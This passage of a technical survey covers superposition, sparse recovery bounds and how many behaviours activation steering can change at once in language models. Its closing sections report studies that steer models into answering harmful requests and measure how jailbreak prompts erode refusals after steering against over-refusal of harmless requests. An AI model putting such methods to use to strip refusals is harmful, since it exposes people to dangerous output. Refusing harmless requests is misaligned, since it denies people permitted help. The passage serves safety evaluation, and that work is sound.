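Vompa checked the theory on artificial dictionaries of 512 to 4,096 features in 64 to 512 dimensions, with 2 to 24 features active. Vompa ran 40,000 trials for each combination of settings and compared the results with the theory only where there were at least 100 failures. As failures became rarer, the observed failure rate approached the normal approximation's prediction. These simulations confirm the calculation for random dictionaries, but they do not test whether a language model's features behave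 like random ones. Vompa calls the connection to language models speculative.

In a real model, the set of active features is not independent of the feature directions. Features that often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can have similar directions, and each then strengthens the other's reading. This helps on ordinary text but could cause false readings on an unusual phrase such as "Christmas in July". Noise adds its variance to that of the interference, so more of either leaves less tolerance for the other. A steering vector has to fit within the same tolerance.

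### Thresholds on a given dictionary

Ivanitskiy and colleagues make the opposite choice about what is random. They start with a given dictionary of unit feature directions, and let each feature be present independently with probability k/m, so that k features are present on average. Each reading passes through a ReLU whose bias is close to −½, as described earlier. If the directions spread evenly over the space, the outputs identify all the present features, with probability at least 1 − η, whenever

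k ≤ d(1/(8 ln(2m/η)) − μ/6).

For very low coherence μ, this allows k up to order d/log m, which agrees with Vompa's result.

The μ/6 term makes a large difference at realistic sizes. With d = 4,096, a million features and η = 1%, the right-hand side is positive only if μ is below 0.039. Random directions have a coherence of about 0.11, so the theorem guarantees nothing for them until the width reaches about 36,000. Even for directions that met the Welch bound, it would guarantee only 16 active features. The proof has to allow for the largest overlap in the dictionary, whereas Vompa's proof can average over random directions.

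Ivanitskiy and colleagues find an exact criterion for when a bias can separate present from absent features in the worst case. Each feature's highest reading when absent must be below its lowest reading when present. The highest occurs when the k features with the largest positive overlaps are present, and the lowest when the feature appears with the k − 1 features whose overlaps are most negative. So for every feature, the k largest positive overlaps plus the magnitudes of the k − 1 most negative ones must total less than 1. Anyone who has the dictionary can check this by sorting the overlaps, whereas the conditions that guarantee basis pursuit are hard to verify for a given matrix. For random directions in the worked example, the criterion gives a limit between four and seven active features.

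In an equiangular tight frame, all overlaps have the same size μ, the smallest the Welch bound allows. When such a frame has more than d + 1 real directions, positive and negative overlaps are nearly balanced. The worst case can then include both kinds, and the condition becomes (2k − 1)μ < 1. For m much larger than d, the largest k that satisfies this condition is about √d/2, or about 32 at d = 4,096, if a suitable frame exists.

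This limit is consistent with the lower bound of Garg and colleagues, even though it has no log m term. A frame of this kind can have at most d(d + 1)/2 directions, about 8.4 million at this width. Since m cannot grow faster than d², log m is at most a constant times log k, and the two logarithms in the lower bound cancel.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate their method with a frame of 50 directions in 25 dimensions, whose overlaps are all ±1/7. Their theorem guarantees recovery only when at most three features are present. In the illustration, six are present and a threshold at 6/7 still identifies all of them correctly, although the same readout method would fail on some sets of four.

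### How the guarantees fit together

The last column of the table applies each guarantee to a million features at d = 4,096. It uses ε = ½ for readings without a threshold, and a 1% chance of failure for probabilistic guarantees.

| Reader | Inputs it must handle | Width or limit | What must be known or assumed | Largest guaranteed k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis pursuit | Every k-sparse input | d of order k log(m/k) | All feature directions, which must satisfy a condition such as restricted isometry | Depends on unstated constants |
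| One linear probe per feature | Every k-sparse input | Order k² log m is enough; order (k²/log k) log(m/k) is necessary | Only the probes, chosen in advance | 4, for random directions |
| Each feature's own direction | One active set, fixed in advance | d of order k log m | Random directions | 26 |
| Own direction and threshold, features on or off | Most random active sets | k up to order d/log m | Evenly spread directions with very low coherence; average interference | None for random directions |
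| Own direction and threshold, features on or off | Every active set of up to k features | k of about √d/2 | An equiangular tight frame | About 32, if one exists |

The first two rows differ in the reader. Basis pursuit uses the whole activation, and the fact that few features are active, to separate those features from interference, whereas a fixed probe responds to interference the same way whatever its source. The second and third rows differ in which sets of active features the reader must handle. In a few of the many possible sets, the features' interference all points the same way, and a reader that must work for every set has to work for these too. A text that activates 26 features at random is very unlikely to produce such a set.

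Which row applies to a language model depends partly on what its later layers can do. A single layer acts roughly like a set of linear probes with thresholds. Several layers could in principle do more. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can run iterative sparse-recovery algorithms, but nobody has shown that trained language models do so.

When Vompa tested such algorithms on real activations, using SAEs on one layer of the language model Qwen3-4B, the gain from nonlinear reading depended heavily on the algorithm. Replacing the activations with a standard one-step SAE's reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss by 0.100, from a baseline of 1.98. Matching pursuit, which repeatedly finds the strongest feature and subtracts its contribution before looking for the next, reduced this increase to 0.041. A different iterative method, which adjusts all the values together and keeps the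 largest, did no better than the one-step SAE after four rounds and worse after sixteen. Vompa attributes the difference to a few very large values in the model's activations, which subtraction removes before they can distort the rest.

### Storing features and computing with them

In all these results, the required width grows only logarithmically with the total number of features m. A layer can therefore store exponentially many features in its width if few are active at once. A network also has to compute new features from the stored ones, which requires a much larger network than storage alone.

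*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) studies networks that compute many logical ANDs at once, so each output feature is present exactly when two particular input features are both present. The architecture is fixed, and the parameters determine which pairs the network computes and in what order. There are at least m′! different ordered lists of m′ outputs, so the parameters must contain at least log₂(m′!) bits, or roughly m′ log₂ m′. A network with a fixed number of layers, n neurons per layer and a fixed number of bits per parameter has only order n² bits, so it can compute at most order n²/log n features.

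The limit still holds if the network makes mistakes on a fixed fraction of inputs, provided that fraction is below half. Adler and Shavit choose tasks that differ on so many inputs that no single network could stay within this error rate on two of them. Error-correcting codes work the same way. With all constants set to 1, a network with 4,096 neurons per layer could compute one or two million features. The true constants are unknown, but the calculation makes a feature count in the millions more plausible at this width than one exponential in d.

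Adler and Shavit also show that a network can come close to the limit. Their construction computes any such list of ANDs exactly with order √m′ log m′ neurons when at most two input features are present. In its simplest part, each output has a random set of neurons that both of its inputs feed into. With a bias of −1, a neuron in the set stays at zero if only one input is present and becomes active if both are. Averaging over the set weakens the interference from other outputs that share some of the neurons. Later work found the same routing in small networks trained in the ordinary way. The number of neurons needed grows exponentially with the number of input features present at once, so the construction is practical only for very sparse inputs.

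A network built for one particular task can exceed this limit, because the limit applies to architectures that must be able to perform any task in the family. Shi and colleagues describe a construction by Hänni and colleagues that makes all pairwise ANDs of m stored features readable with about √m neurons, up to logarithmic factors. With n neurons, that gives roughly n⁴ outputs, but the set of outputs is fixed, so the parameters do not have to specify it.

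Hänni and colleagues also found that suitable random networks already make all pairwise ANDs approximately readable. A successful probe for "French and polite" is therefore not evidence that a model uses this combination in its own computation. Training also does not always find an efficient shared code. In one experiment that Shi and colleagues review, a network with 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse features. When training minimised squared error, the network handled half of the features and ignored the rest. When training penalised large errors more heavily, it handled all 100, using five to seven neurons for each.

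## How many behaviours the guarantees allow to be steered together

If steering a behaviour amounts to making one more feature active, the guarantees for reading features also limit how many behaviours someone can steer together. In the running example of a million features in 4,096 dimensions, suppose the text has already activated ten features. The guarantees then allow between zero and about 190 steered behaviours, depending mainly on how later layers read the activation. With one linear probe per feature and a typical combination of features, they allow four behaviours at twice normal strength.

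### Available, simultaneous and protected

Three numbers are easy to confuse: how many behaviours someone could steer one at a time, how many they steer at once (s), and how many features there are whose readings must stay the same meanwhile (r).

The guarantees can allow a great many behaviours to be steered one at a time. With ten features active and one behaviour steered at α = 2, a small extension of Vompa's theorem (explained below) gives a 99% probability that every reading stays within ½ of its true value, for up to about 4 × 10¹³ random feature directions. By Adler and Shavit's limit, a network of this width probably can't compute nearly that many features, so the number of available directions doesn't restrict steering. But testing thousands of steering vectors one at a time gives little evidence that ten of them will work together.

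The number of behaviours that can be steered together grows at most in proportion to the width d. It also depends on r, the number of readings that must stay accurate, because keeping a hundred accurate is easier than keeping a million. The guarantees in the previous section protect every feature, but a user may care about only a few dozen, such as factual accuracy, refusal of dangerous requests and the language of the answer.

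### From reading to control

The argument that carries the guarantees over to steering has five premises:

1. An activation is a sum of a few feature directions, each scaled by its feature's value.
2. Steering a behaviour raises the value of one chosen feature by α and changes no other value.
3. Later layers read the features in a known way, for example with one linear probe each.
4. A feature is undisturbed if its reading stays within ε of its true value.
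5. A steered feature affects other readings exactly as a naturally active feature with the same value would.

If all five hold, the steered activation is the activation of a different sparse list of values. If the steered features were previously absent, the new list has k + s nonzero values, s of which equal α. Any theorem that guarantees accurate readings for this list also guarantees that steering does not disturb the other features.

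Every premise is doubtful for real models, but it is easier to see how much each doubt matters once the budgets are known.

### The budget for each kind of reader

The budgets below are calculated from the recovery theorems, not stated in them or measured in a model. The calculations assume random feature directions, d = 4,096, m = 1,000,000 and, unless noted, ε = ½.

The strictest requirement is that linear probes work for every combination of features. Garg and colleagues bound the interference on any reading by adding up the largest overlap for each active feature. A feature with value α contributes α times as much, so the total is at most μ(k + sα). The coherence μ is about 0.116 in this example, which gives

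k + sα ≤ ε/μ ≈ 4.3.

With two features already active, this guarantee allows two behaviours to be steered at α = 1 or one at α = 2, but with ten active it allows none.

The budget is larger if the probes only have to work for a typical combination. Vompa's theorem assumes that feature values lie between −1 and 1, but the proof first bounds the interference by the sum of the squared values, and only then replaces that sum with k. Keeping the sum allows larger values. For r protected readings and a failure probability η, the condition becomes

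k + sα² ≤ dε² / (2 ln(2r/η)).

The steering strength α is squared, as in the earlier estimate of background interference. When all million readings need protection and η is 1%, the right-hand side is 26.8. Ten active features use 10 of that, leaving 16.8. Each behaviour steered at α = 2 uses 4, so the guarantee allows four to be steered together.

A separate result suggests that the limit of 26 is not far too low. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies features that are either on or off and have random directions, and calculates how many can be active before threshold readers start to make errors. For single features and a threshold of ½, its formula predicts that a layer goes from usually making no errors to usually making some at about 45 active features. A failure rate of 1% requires staying well below that, so 26 is plausible. Raising the threshold to about 0.68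 would move this transition to about 83 active features, because almost all of the million readings belong to absent features, and a higher threshold makes these less likely to be read as active.

Later layers also need to detect combinations, such as "French and polite". Li and colleagues analyse a layer with one unit for every pair of features, where each unit adds the two readings and compares the sum with a threshold. If the threshold is halfway between the sums expected for one feature and for both, errors start at about 24 active features instead of 45. The errors also cluster, because one badly disturbed reading affects every pair that includes it. If later layers mostly use such combinations, the room for steering could be about half as large.

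Basis pursuit, the nonlinear reader, allows far more. *The Convex Geometry of Linear Inverse Problems* (2010) proves that it recovers a given vector with k nonzero values from random measurements, with high probability, once d reaches

2k ln(m/k) + 5k/4 + 1.

At d = 4,096 this allows 227 nonzero values, or 203 if the failure probability must be at most 1%. Recovery is exact, so the size of the values doesn't matter, and a behaviour steered at α = 10 counts the same towards the limit as one steered at α = 1. If ten features are already active, up to 193 behaviours can be steered under the limit of 203. Both this result and Vompa's theorem assume that the combination is chosen independently of the random directions, so the difference between 26 and 203 comes from the reader, not from easier inputs.

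The table shows how many behaviours fit alongside ten active features. The probabilistic budgets allow a 1% chance of failure.

| Reader and requirement | Budget | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, every combination, all readings within 0.5 | k + sα ≤ 4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear, typical combination, all readings within 0.5 | k + sα² ≤ 26.8 | 16 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| The same, all readings within 0.25 | k + sα² ≤ 6.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
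| The same, 100 named readings within 0.5 | k + sα² ≤ 51.7 | 41 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| The same, 100 named readings within 0.25 | k + sα² ≤ 12.9 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Basis pursuit, typical combination, all values exact | k + s ≤ 203 | 193 | 193 | 193 | 193 |

For linear readers, the tolerance ε matters most. Halving it divides the typical-case budget by four, to 6.7, which is less than the text's ten active features already use. Protecting 100 readings instead of a million only doubles the budget, because r appears inside a logarithm. Doubling the width also doubles the budget, but it more than doubles the number of behaviours at α = 2, from four to ten, because the text's own features still use the same amount.

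If 50 features are already active, they exceed the typical-case limit of 26.8 before any steering. This isn't necessarily a serious problem, since 50 active features caused only about three false detections among a million absent features in the earlier example. A model that works well under those conditions must tolerate some errors. If 100 false detections were acceptable, the normal approximation would raise the limit on k + sα² to about 74, which would allow six behaviours to be steered at α = 2 alongside the 50 active features.

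### Protecting named features exactly

Someone who knows which features to protect can choose a steering vector that leaves their readings unchanged, at least in the layer where the vector is added. Steering shifts reading j by α⟨bⱼ, v⟩, which is zero if v is perpendicular to the probe bⱼ. Protecting r features therefore imposes r linear conditions on a vector with d coordinates. For any r below d, some v meets these conditions and still moves the target's reading, unless the target's probe is a linear combination of the protected probes. In the earlier example of "cat" and "happy", the cat direction meets the condition for r = 1, since it is perpendicular to the happy probe.

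The construction of v starts with the target's feature direction a and subtracts its projection onto the space spanned by the protected probes, leaving a remainder a′. If the directions are random, the projection has on average a fraction r/d of a's squared length. This follows from a standard fact in *The Convex Geometry of Linear Inverse Problems* that a random Gaussian vector has typical length √d, while its projection onto an r-dimensional subspace has typical length √r.

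The remainder therefore has squared length of about 1 − r/d. If the target's probe is its own direction a, the target's reading of a′ is ⟨a, a′⟩, which is also 1 − r/d. Raising the target's reading by α then requires multiplying a′ by α/(1 − r/d), and the added vector has length

α / √(1 − r/d).

The next table shows how this length grows. The last column gives the largest α at which steering one behaviour keeps all the unnamed readings within ½, under the typical-case budget with ten features active.

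| Named features protected exactly | Length of the added vector, compared with α | Largest α for one behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.15 | 3.6 |
| 2,048 | 1.41 | 2.9 |
| 3,000 | 1.93 | 2.1 |
| 4,000 | 6.5 | 0.6 |

Protecting a thousand named features makes the vector only 15% longer, but the longer vector shifts the unnamed features more. At α = 1 without protection, the squared shifts in all other readings sum to about 243, of which the thousand named features contribute only about 0.24. Removing their share raises the total for the remaining features to about 322. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much more the named features matter than the unnamed ones.

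The same method works for several behaviours. The steering vector must meet s conditions that set the targets' readings and r conditions that keep the protected readings fixed, which is possible whenever the s + r probes are linearly independent. At d = 4,096, someone could therefore raise a hundred features by exactly 2 each while keeping another thousand fixed. With random directions, however, the added vector would have a squared length of about 547, twenty times the typical-case budget, and about 170,000 of the million readings would shift by more than ½.

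Exact protection also requires exact probes. If an estimated probe has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the true one, making v perpendicular to the estimate still leaves about 44% of the typical shift. A protected feature can also change in later layers, because those layers compute new values from readings that the steering changed.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports evidence of the same weakness in contrastive activation addition, a common method that builds steering vectors from contrasting pairs of prompts. Here the interventions protected capabilities on a set of tests, not the readings of individual features. They moved the target behaviour much more effectively than control vectors did, but they could still degrade capabilities that those tests did not cover.

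### Where the premises fail

#### Sparse sums and random directions

The budgets treat an activation as only a sum of a few features. Shi and colleagues review evidence that SAEs leave behind a dense component, which is present on most inputs. The theorems for sparse vectors do not cover such a component, but its effect on linear readers is easy to estimate. If it is unrelated to the feature directions, a component of length 3 causes as much interference as nine features at normal strength. With ten features active, it would reduce the number of behaviours that can be steered at α = 2 from four to one, unless later layers subtract it.

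Some features also lie on curves. Shi and colleagues describe experiments on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which represent the days of the week around a circle in the activation space. Replacing only the activation's component in the plane of the circle reproduced most of the effect of replacing the whole layer's activation. The step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday, so steering "one day later" would need a vector that depends on the current day rather than a fixed one.

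The assumption of random directions is also doubtful. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) argues that features related in meaning are likely to have aligned directions, and that researchers have too often treated off-target effects as random interference. The average disturbance may still be close to what random directions would produce, as Borobia and colleagues found for real dictionaries. But a feature whose direction overlaps the steering vector by 0.25 shifts by ½ at α = 2, which uses up the whole tolerance however few features are active.

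#### What a steering vector adds

Steering vectors rarely raise exactly one feature. They pick up stray differences between prompts, and vectors for different behaviours can overlap. *ORBIT* (2026) compared vectors for several tones of writing at one layer of a model. The cosine similarity was −0.45 between "concise" and "expert", and 0.46 between "casual" and "empathetic".

These overlaps change how much of the budget a pair uses. For features whose directions are unrelated to the added vector, the amount used is that vector's squared length. Two perpendicular vectors at α = 2 have a combined squared length of 8. If the vectors overlap by c, and each behaviour's probe is its own vector, raising both readings by 2 requires a squared length of 8/(1 + c). This is about 14.5 for "concise" and "expert", which partly cancel each other, but only 5.5 for "casual" and "empathetic". One opposed pair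 could therefore use nearly all the budget that ten active features leave.

*ORBIT* also found that the vectors' lengths differed substantially, and that different vectors were longest at different layers. Adding such vectors without rescaling them may mostly steer one behaviour.

A behaviour may also need more than one direction. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) notes that most methods assume one direction per behaviour, and it allows several, each with its own strength. A behaviour that needs three perpendicular directions, each at α = 2, uses 12 units of the linear budget instead of 4, and three of the 203 places for basis pursuit instead of one.

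The same paper also suppresses behaviours by ablation, which removes whatever part of the activation lies along the chosen directions. This can leave much more room for steering other behaviours than adding a vector does, because in the additive model, removing a feature that is present reduces the number of active features by one. When the feature is absent, subtracting a fixed vector from every activation takes up as much room as adding it.

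Imprecise steering vectors are a particular problem for basis pursuit, because its guarantee is independent of steering strength only if the added vector is exactly a sum of a few feature directions. Anything else acts as noise. Suppose a steering vector has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the intended direction, and the rest doesn't match any small set of features. At α = 2, the stray part has a length of 0.87. With 50 features active in total, including the steered ones, the noisy version of the theorem only bounds the combined error in the recovered values at about 3.9, which is too loose to be useful at a tolerance of ½.

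#### How later layers read

Nobody knows which kind of reader a language model resembles, and at α = 2 the kind of reader alone changes the number of behaviours the guarantees allow to be steered together from 4 to 193.

It is also unclear how many features are read at each layer. Garg and colleagues observe that the next layer has only as many linear probes as neurons, and infer that it must do more than extract individual features. If it has 16,384 neurons and each reads one feature, only those readings need immediate protection from interference, and the typical-case budget rises from 26 to 34. The calculation for pairs suggests that neurons combining many features would be more exposed to interference.

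#### Strengths beyond the normal range

The formulas treat a feature with value 5 as five times a normal feature, but later layers were trained on normal values. Most transformers also rescale the activation to a fixed length before each layer processes it. Vompa points out that this does not change the ratio of signal to interference, since both shrink by the same factor. However, the next layer's biases do not shrink.

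Suppose the activation contains only ten features at normal strength, so its squared length is about 10. Adding four behaviours at α = 2 raises this to 26. After rescaling, every reading is √(10/26), or 0.62, times its value without steering, even if all the directions are perfectly perpendicular. In a real model the loss could be smaller, since the activation may contain other components that make it longer to begin with.

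Very strong steering can push activations outside the model's normal range. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment on removing concepts from image generators by changing autoencoder latents. At the median strength tested, 45% to 100% of the modified activations had lengths outside the normal range, depending on the autoencoder. For language models, *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) warns that such departures can make the output incoherent, and that adding several vectors at different layers can compound the problem. Neither the linear budgets nor basis pursuit accounts for these departures.

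#### Readings and behaviour

Even an accurate reading is weak evidence about behaviour by itself, because the model may not use the feature. GPT-2 small has clear circular representations of days and months, but Shi and colleagues report that it answered only 8 of 49 questions about days correctly. In another test on the same model, 7 of 83 concepts closely matched an SAE direction, and intervening on one of those seven had no effect. Disturbing an unused feature does no harm, so a budget that protects all million readings may be too strict. It may also be too lenient, since later layers can combine many shifts of less than ½ into a large one.

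### A capacity for causal effects

A limit on steering should count the behaviours that someone can change without changing others. Shi and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet defined a capacity of this kind. They distinguish seven quantities that researchers have used in discussions of capacity:

- the ratio of features to dimensions
- the fraction of a dimension that each feature receives
- the Welch bound on overlaps
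- the width needed for linear reading
- the width needed for sparse recovery
- the number of messages a layer can distinguish at finite precision
- the number of functions a network can compute.

None of them depends on what happens to the output when someone intervenes.

According to Shi and colleagues, a definition would first have to specify the candidate features, the interventions allowed, the tolerated effect and the behaviours that should stay the same. For steering, this could mean choosing a list of behaviours, a maximum strength, a minimum change in each target and a maximum change in everything else, all measured on a stated set of prompts. The capacity would be the largest number of behaviours that can be steered together within these limits, so it would depend on all of these choices, just as the reading budgets depend on ε, α and r.

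The definition would also need a rule against counting the same control twice. A vector for politeness and the same vector at 1.1 times the length both pass a test of causal effect, but they don't control two behaviours. Nor do two vectors with different labels if they always change the output in the same way. The rule could require that someone can raise each behaviour while holding the others fixed, but this might also exclude behaviours that are distinct but hard to separate, such as politeness and formality.

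Such a capacity could differ greatly from the budgets above. Shi and colleagues cite a study in which a small part of a concept vector's variance accounted for much of its measured effect on the output. If the same is true of steering vectors, removing the rest of the vector could preserve most of the intended change. For example, cutting the squared length to a quarter would allow four times as many behaviours under the typical-case linear budget.

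## Side effects measured when one behaviour is steered

The budgets above count readings, but experiments mostly measure side effects. They test something that steering should not affect, such as general knowledge, with and without the steering vector. The experiments in this section steer one behaviour at a time, so none of the damage comes from combining vectors. Interference is still only one of four possible causes, and a benchmark score combines their effects.

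### Four causes and how to tell them apart

If steering a model towards short answers makes its explanations worse, there are several possible causes. The direction for short answers may overlap with a direction that later layers use to control how much the model explains. The steering vector may also carry casualness, if the short example answers used to build it were more casual than the long ones. The two behaviours may themselves be linked, since a short answer has less room for explanation. Finally, strong steering may push activations outside their range in training, making everything the model writes worse.

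No standard procedure separates these causes, but the additive model suggests a test for each:

| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Contaminated vector | Rebuild the vector from prompts that match on the other property, such as equally casual short and long answers | The side effect shrinks |
| Overlapping directions | Remove the rebuilt vector's component along the other behaviour's probe, then restore its effect on the target | The remaining side effect shrinks |
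| Real dependence | Obtain equally short answers without steering, by prompting or by selecting naturally short ones | The same loss appears |
| Activations outside their normal range | Lower the strength until activations return to the range seen on ordinary text | The side effect disappears, but part of the intended effect remains |

The contamination test has to come before the overlap test, because removing the component along a probe also removes any contamination along it. The range test is the least conclusive because thresholds in later layers can also hide weak interference.

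### Linear gains and quadratic losses

*Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) derives how the intended effect and the damage should grow with steering strength α. Here α is the raw length of the added vector, not a multiple of a normal feature value. A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and the token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit. Each logit is the inner product of the final activation with a fixed vector for that token. For small α, steering changes the final activation in proportion to α, so every logit also changes in proportion to α.

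Suppose steering raises the logit of every desired answer by at least cα more than that of any undesired answer. The odds of a desired answer then grow by a factor of at least e^(cα). If B is the probability of a desired answer minus that of an undesired one, and B₀ is its value without steering, then

B ≥ tanh(cα/2 + arctanh B₀).

This curve is nearly straight in the middle and flattens towards 1, so the gain is roughly linear unless the model almost never or almost always shows the behaviour already.

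For unrelated questions, Wolf and colleagues assume that steering changes the logits at random, favouring neither correct nor incorrect answers. The simplest case is a question with two possible answers, where the model gives the correct one probability P₀. Let x be the change, per unit of α, in the correct answer's logit relative to the wrong one's. For small α, the probability of the correct answer becomes approximately

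P₀ + P₀(1 − P₀)xα − P₀(1 − P₀)(P₀ − ½)x²α².

Since x is as likely to be negative as positive, the term in α averages to zero over many questions. The term in α² does not cancel, because x² is never negative, and it is a loss whenever P₀ is above one half. For example, if a model gives the right answer a probability of 90%, a random change can raise that probability by at most 10 percentage points but can lower it by up to 90.

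In the chat version of Llama 2 13B, Wolf and colleagues found that these random changes had a standard deviation of about 0.5 per unit of α. At α = 1, a typical change would move a probability of 0.90 up to 0.94 or down to 0.85, but the average loss would be only about one percentage point. At α = 2, it would be about 3.5 points. A benchmark average can therefore stay almost constant while the answers to individual questions change considerably.

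The cancellation fails if the steering vector systematically favours wrong answers, which contamination or real dependence could cause. The loss would then grow linearly with α at first. Interference from unrelated directions should produce a quadratic loss, so the shape of the curve is a clue to the cause. The formal theorem is weaker than this averaging argument. It gives only an upper limit on the probability of a correct answer, and that limit usually lies above P₀ at α = 0, so the theorem does not determine how much weak steering lowers the probability.

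Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, building each steering vector from 128 pairs of contrasting prompts. They steered the pretrained models away from harmful or racist answers and the chat models towards them. In the Llama 2 models, a strength of 2.5 was enough to move B from negative to positive. The same vectors only moderately lowered the probability of correct answers to multiple-choice questions on law, genetics and computer science. With much longer vectors, this probability fell towards one quarter, the chance level for four options. Scores on a programming test peaked near zero strength and fell as steering grew stronger in either direction.

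The curves had the predicted shapes, but their steepness agreed less well with the theory. Fitting the curve for the intended effect gave rates of 0.5 to 3, while direct measurements from the logits gave 0.1 to 0.4. For the loss, the fitted rates were 0.33 to 0.66 and the measured ones 0.1 to 0.4.

### The cost of strength across 500 concepts

The 500-concept benchmark mentioned earlier comes from *AXBENCH*, by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025). They steered Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters at two layers each. For each concept and method, they tried 14 steering strengths, chose the one that scored best on five instructions and tested it on five others. The overall score, from 0 to 2, is the harmonic mean of a language model's ratings for concept presence, fluency and instruction following, so a zero on any rating makes the overall score zero.

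The table also shows how well each method detects whether a text contains the concept, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Method | How it works | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Asks for the concept in words | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one vector for both detection and steering | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Difference of means | Subtracts average activations | 0.94 | 0.24 |
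| SAE | Uses the direction whose label matches the concept | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| LAT | Finds the main direction among differences between random pairs of activations | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| PCA | Finds the main direction of variation among texts with the concept | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| Linear probe | Trains a classifier and steers with its weights | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| Supervised steering vector | Trains a vector to make example answers more likely | 0.91 | 0.03 |

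Methods that retrain the model or adapt its activations scored between 0.62 and 0.74. The linear probe detected concepts as well as the difference of means did, but scored less than half as high on steering. This matches the earlier "cat" and "happy" example, where the best direction for reading a feature was a poor one for changing it.

For every method that adds a vector, instruction following fell steadily as strength rose. In the earlier layers, the concept rating rose at first and then fell too. Both would fall if strong steering pushed activations out of their normal range. At lower strengths, the concept itself probably also conflicts with the instruction. Many of the concepts are unrelated to the instruction, and an answer about cooking that keeps mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge follows the instruction less well, whether steering or prompting caused the mentions. But prompting scored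 0.89 despite the same conflict, so the conflict alone cannot explain the low scores for steering.

### Side effects on safety behaviours

*STEERINGSAFETY* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) measured how steering affects behaviours outside its target. The study steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B towards five goals: answering harmful requests, contradicting a supplied text less often, inventing fewer facts, showing less explicit bias, and showing less implicit bias. It then tested each steered model on 17 datasets, which also covered reasoning, honesty, moral and political judgement, and social behaviours such as flattery.

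They measure side effects by entanglement, the root mean square change in score across all the datasets that the steering did not target. Squaring the changes makes an improvement count as much as an equal decline, so high entanglement does not always mean harm.

Social behaviours and moral and political judgement changed most. The highest average entanglement for any category was over 10% in Llama and about 5% in the other two models, while reasoning stayed below 2% in all three. The largest drop in a social behaviour was 76%. The tests may explain part of this difference, because the multiple-choice reasoning tests score only the chosen option, while the social tests score the whole written answer, including its tone.

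The direction of the side effects varied between models. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Some side effects were desirable. One method that made Llama and Qwen answer harmful requests also made them less likely to distort a user's opinion when rewording it.

The next table gives the improvement in the target behaviour divided by entanglement, for Gemma, Llama and Qwen in that order. For harmfulness, "improvement" means answering more harmful requests. A negative number means that steering moved the target behaviour in the wrong direction.

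| Method | Intervention | Harmfulness | Bias | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIM | Removes a difference-of-means direction at all layers | no value / 6.50 / 4.48 | 5.22 / 5.46 / 6.76 | −0.66 / 0.31 / 0.49 |
| ACE | Removes such a direction at one layer and adds a constant | 5.96 / 7.72 / 9.40 | 2.00 / 4.08 / 2.09 | −0.96 / 0.32 / 1.16 |
| CAA | Adds a difference of means from multiple-choice prompts | 0.00 / 0.87 / 0.16 | −0.41 / 4.14 / −0.05 | 0.04 / 0.77 / 0.23 |
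| PCA | Adds the main direction of variation | −0.25 / 0.53 / 0.19 | 1.77 / 2.12 / 5.18 | −0.79 / 1.71 / 0.57 |
| LAT | Adds directions at several layers | −0.73 / −0.28 / 0.30 | 7.05 / 1.40 / 8.70 | −0.31 / 0.19 / 0.89 |

For harmfulness, the two methods that remove a direction did far better than the three that add one. This is consistent with the additive model, in which removing a feature that is present leaves more room than adding a vector. But the methods also differ in their prompts, layers and token positions. And LAT, which adds directions, had the best ratios for bias in two models. The high ratios for bias came with small gains, always below 20%.

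By default, Siu and colleagues rejected vectors that changed the model's responses to ordinary instructions too much. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled. They also tried conditional steering, which intervenes only when a prompt resembles the target cases. For harmfulness, this was as effective as unfiltered steering and caused much less entanglement, because it left other prompts alone. But when they conditionally steered Llama not to contradict its source text, it still became more biased and more willing to answer harmful requests.

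Tests on ordinary prompts can miss side effects. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of specificity, the degree to which steering changes only its target. General specificity means that steering preserves fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means that it preserves closely related behaviours, and robust specificity means that it still preserves them under unusual or hostile prompts.

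Goyal and Daumé steered four models to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They then tested whether the models still refused harmful requests, using plain harmful requests and 2,500 prompts that combined 100 harmful requests with 25 jailbreaks, which are texts written to get around refusals. The table gives the share of safe responses before steering and the range of changes across five methods.

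| Model | Plain requests, before | Change | With jailbreaks, before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.97 | −0.10 to +0.01 | 0.55 | −0.30 to −0.19 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.88 | −0.03 to +0.05 | 0.60 | −0.18 to −0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.95 | −0.08 to +0.01 | 0.92 | −0.15 to −0.08 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.92 | +0.04 | 0.60 | −0.16 to −0.10 |

General abilities mostly survived. The clear exception was the supervised steering vector in Qwen, which lowered accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 0.62 to 0.33.

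When Goyal and Daumé plotted activations along their two main directions of variation, harmful requests with jailbreaks lay close to harmless requests. A jailbreak may leave a model refusing but close to the point where it would comply, so a shift too small to affect its response to a plain harmful request would make it comply. If so, a stable score on plain harmful requests does not show that steering left the model's tendency to refuse unchanged.

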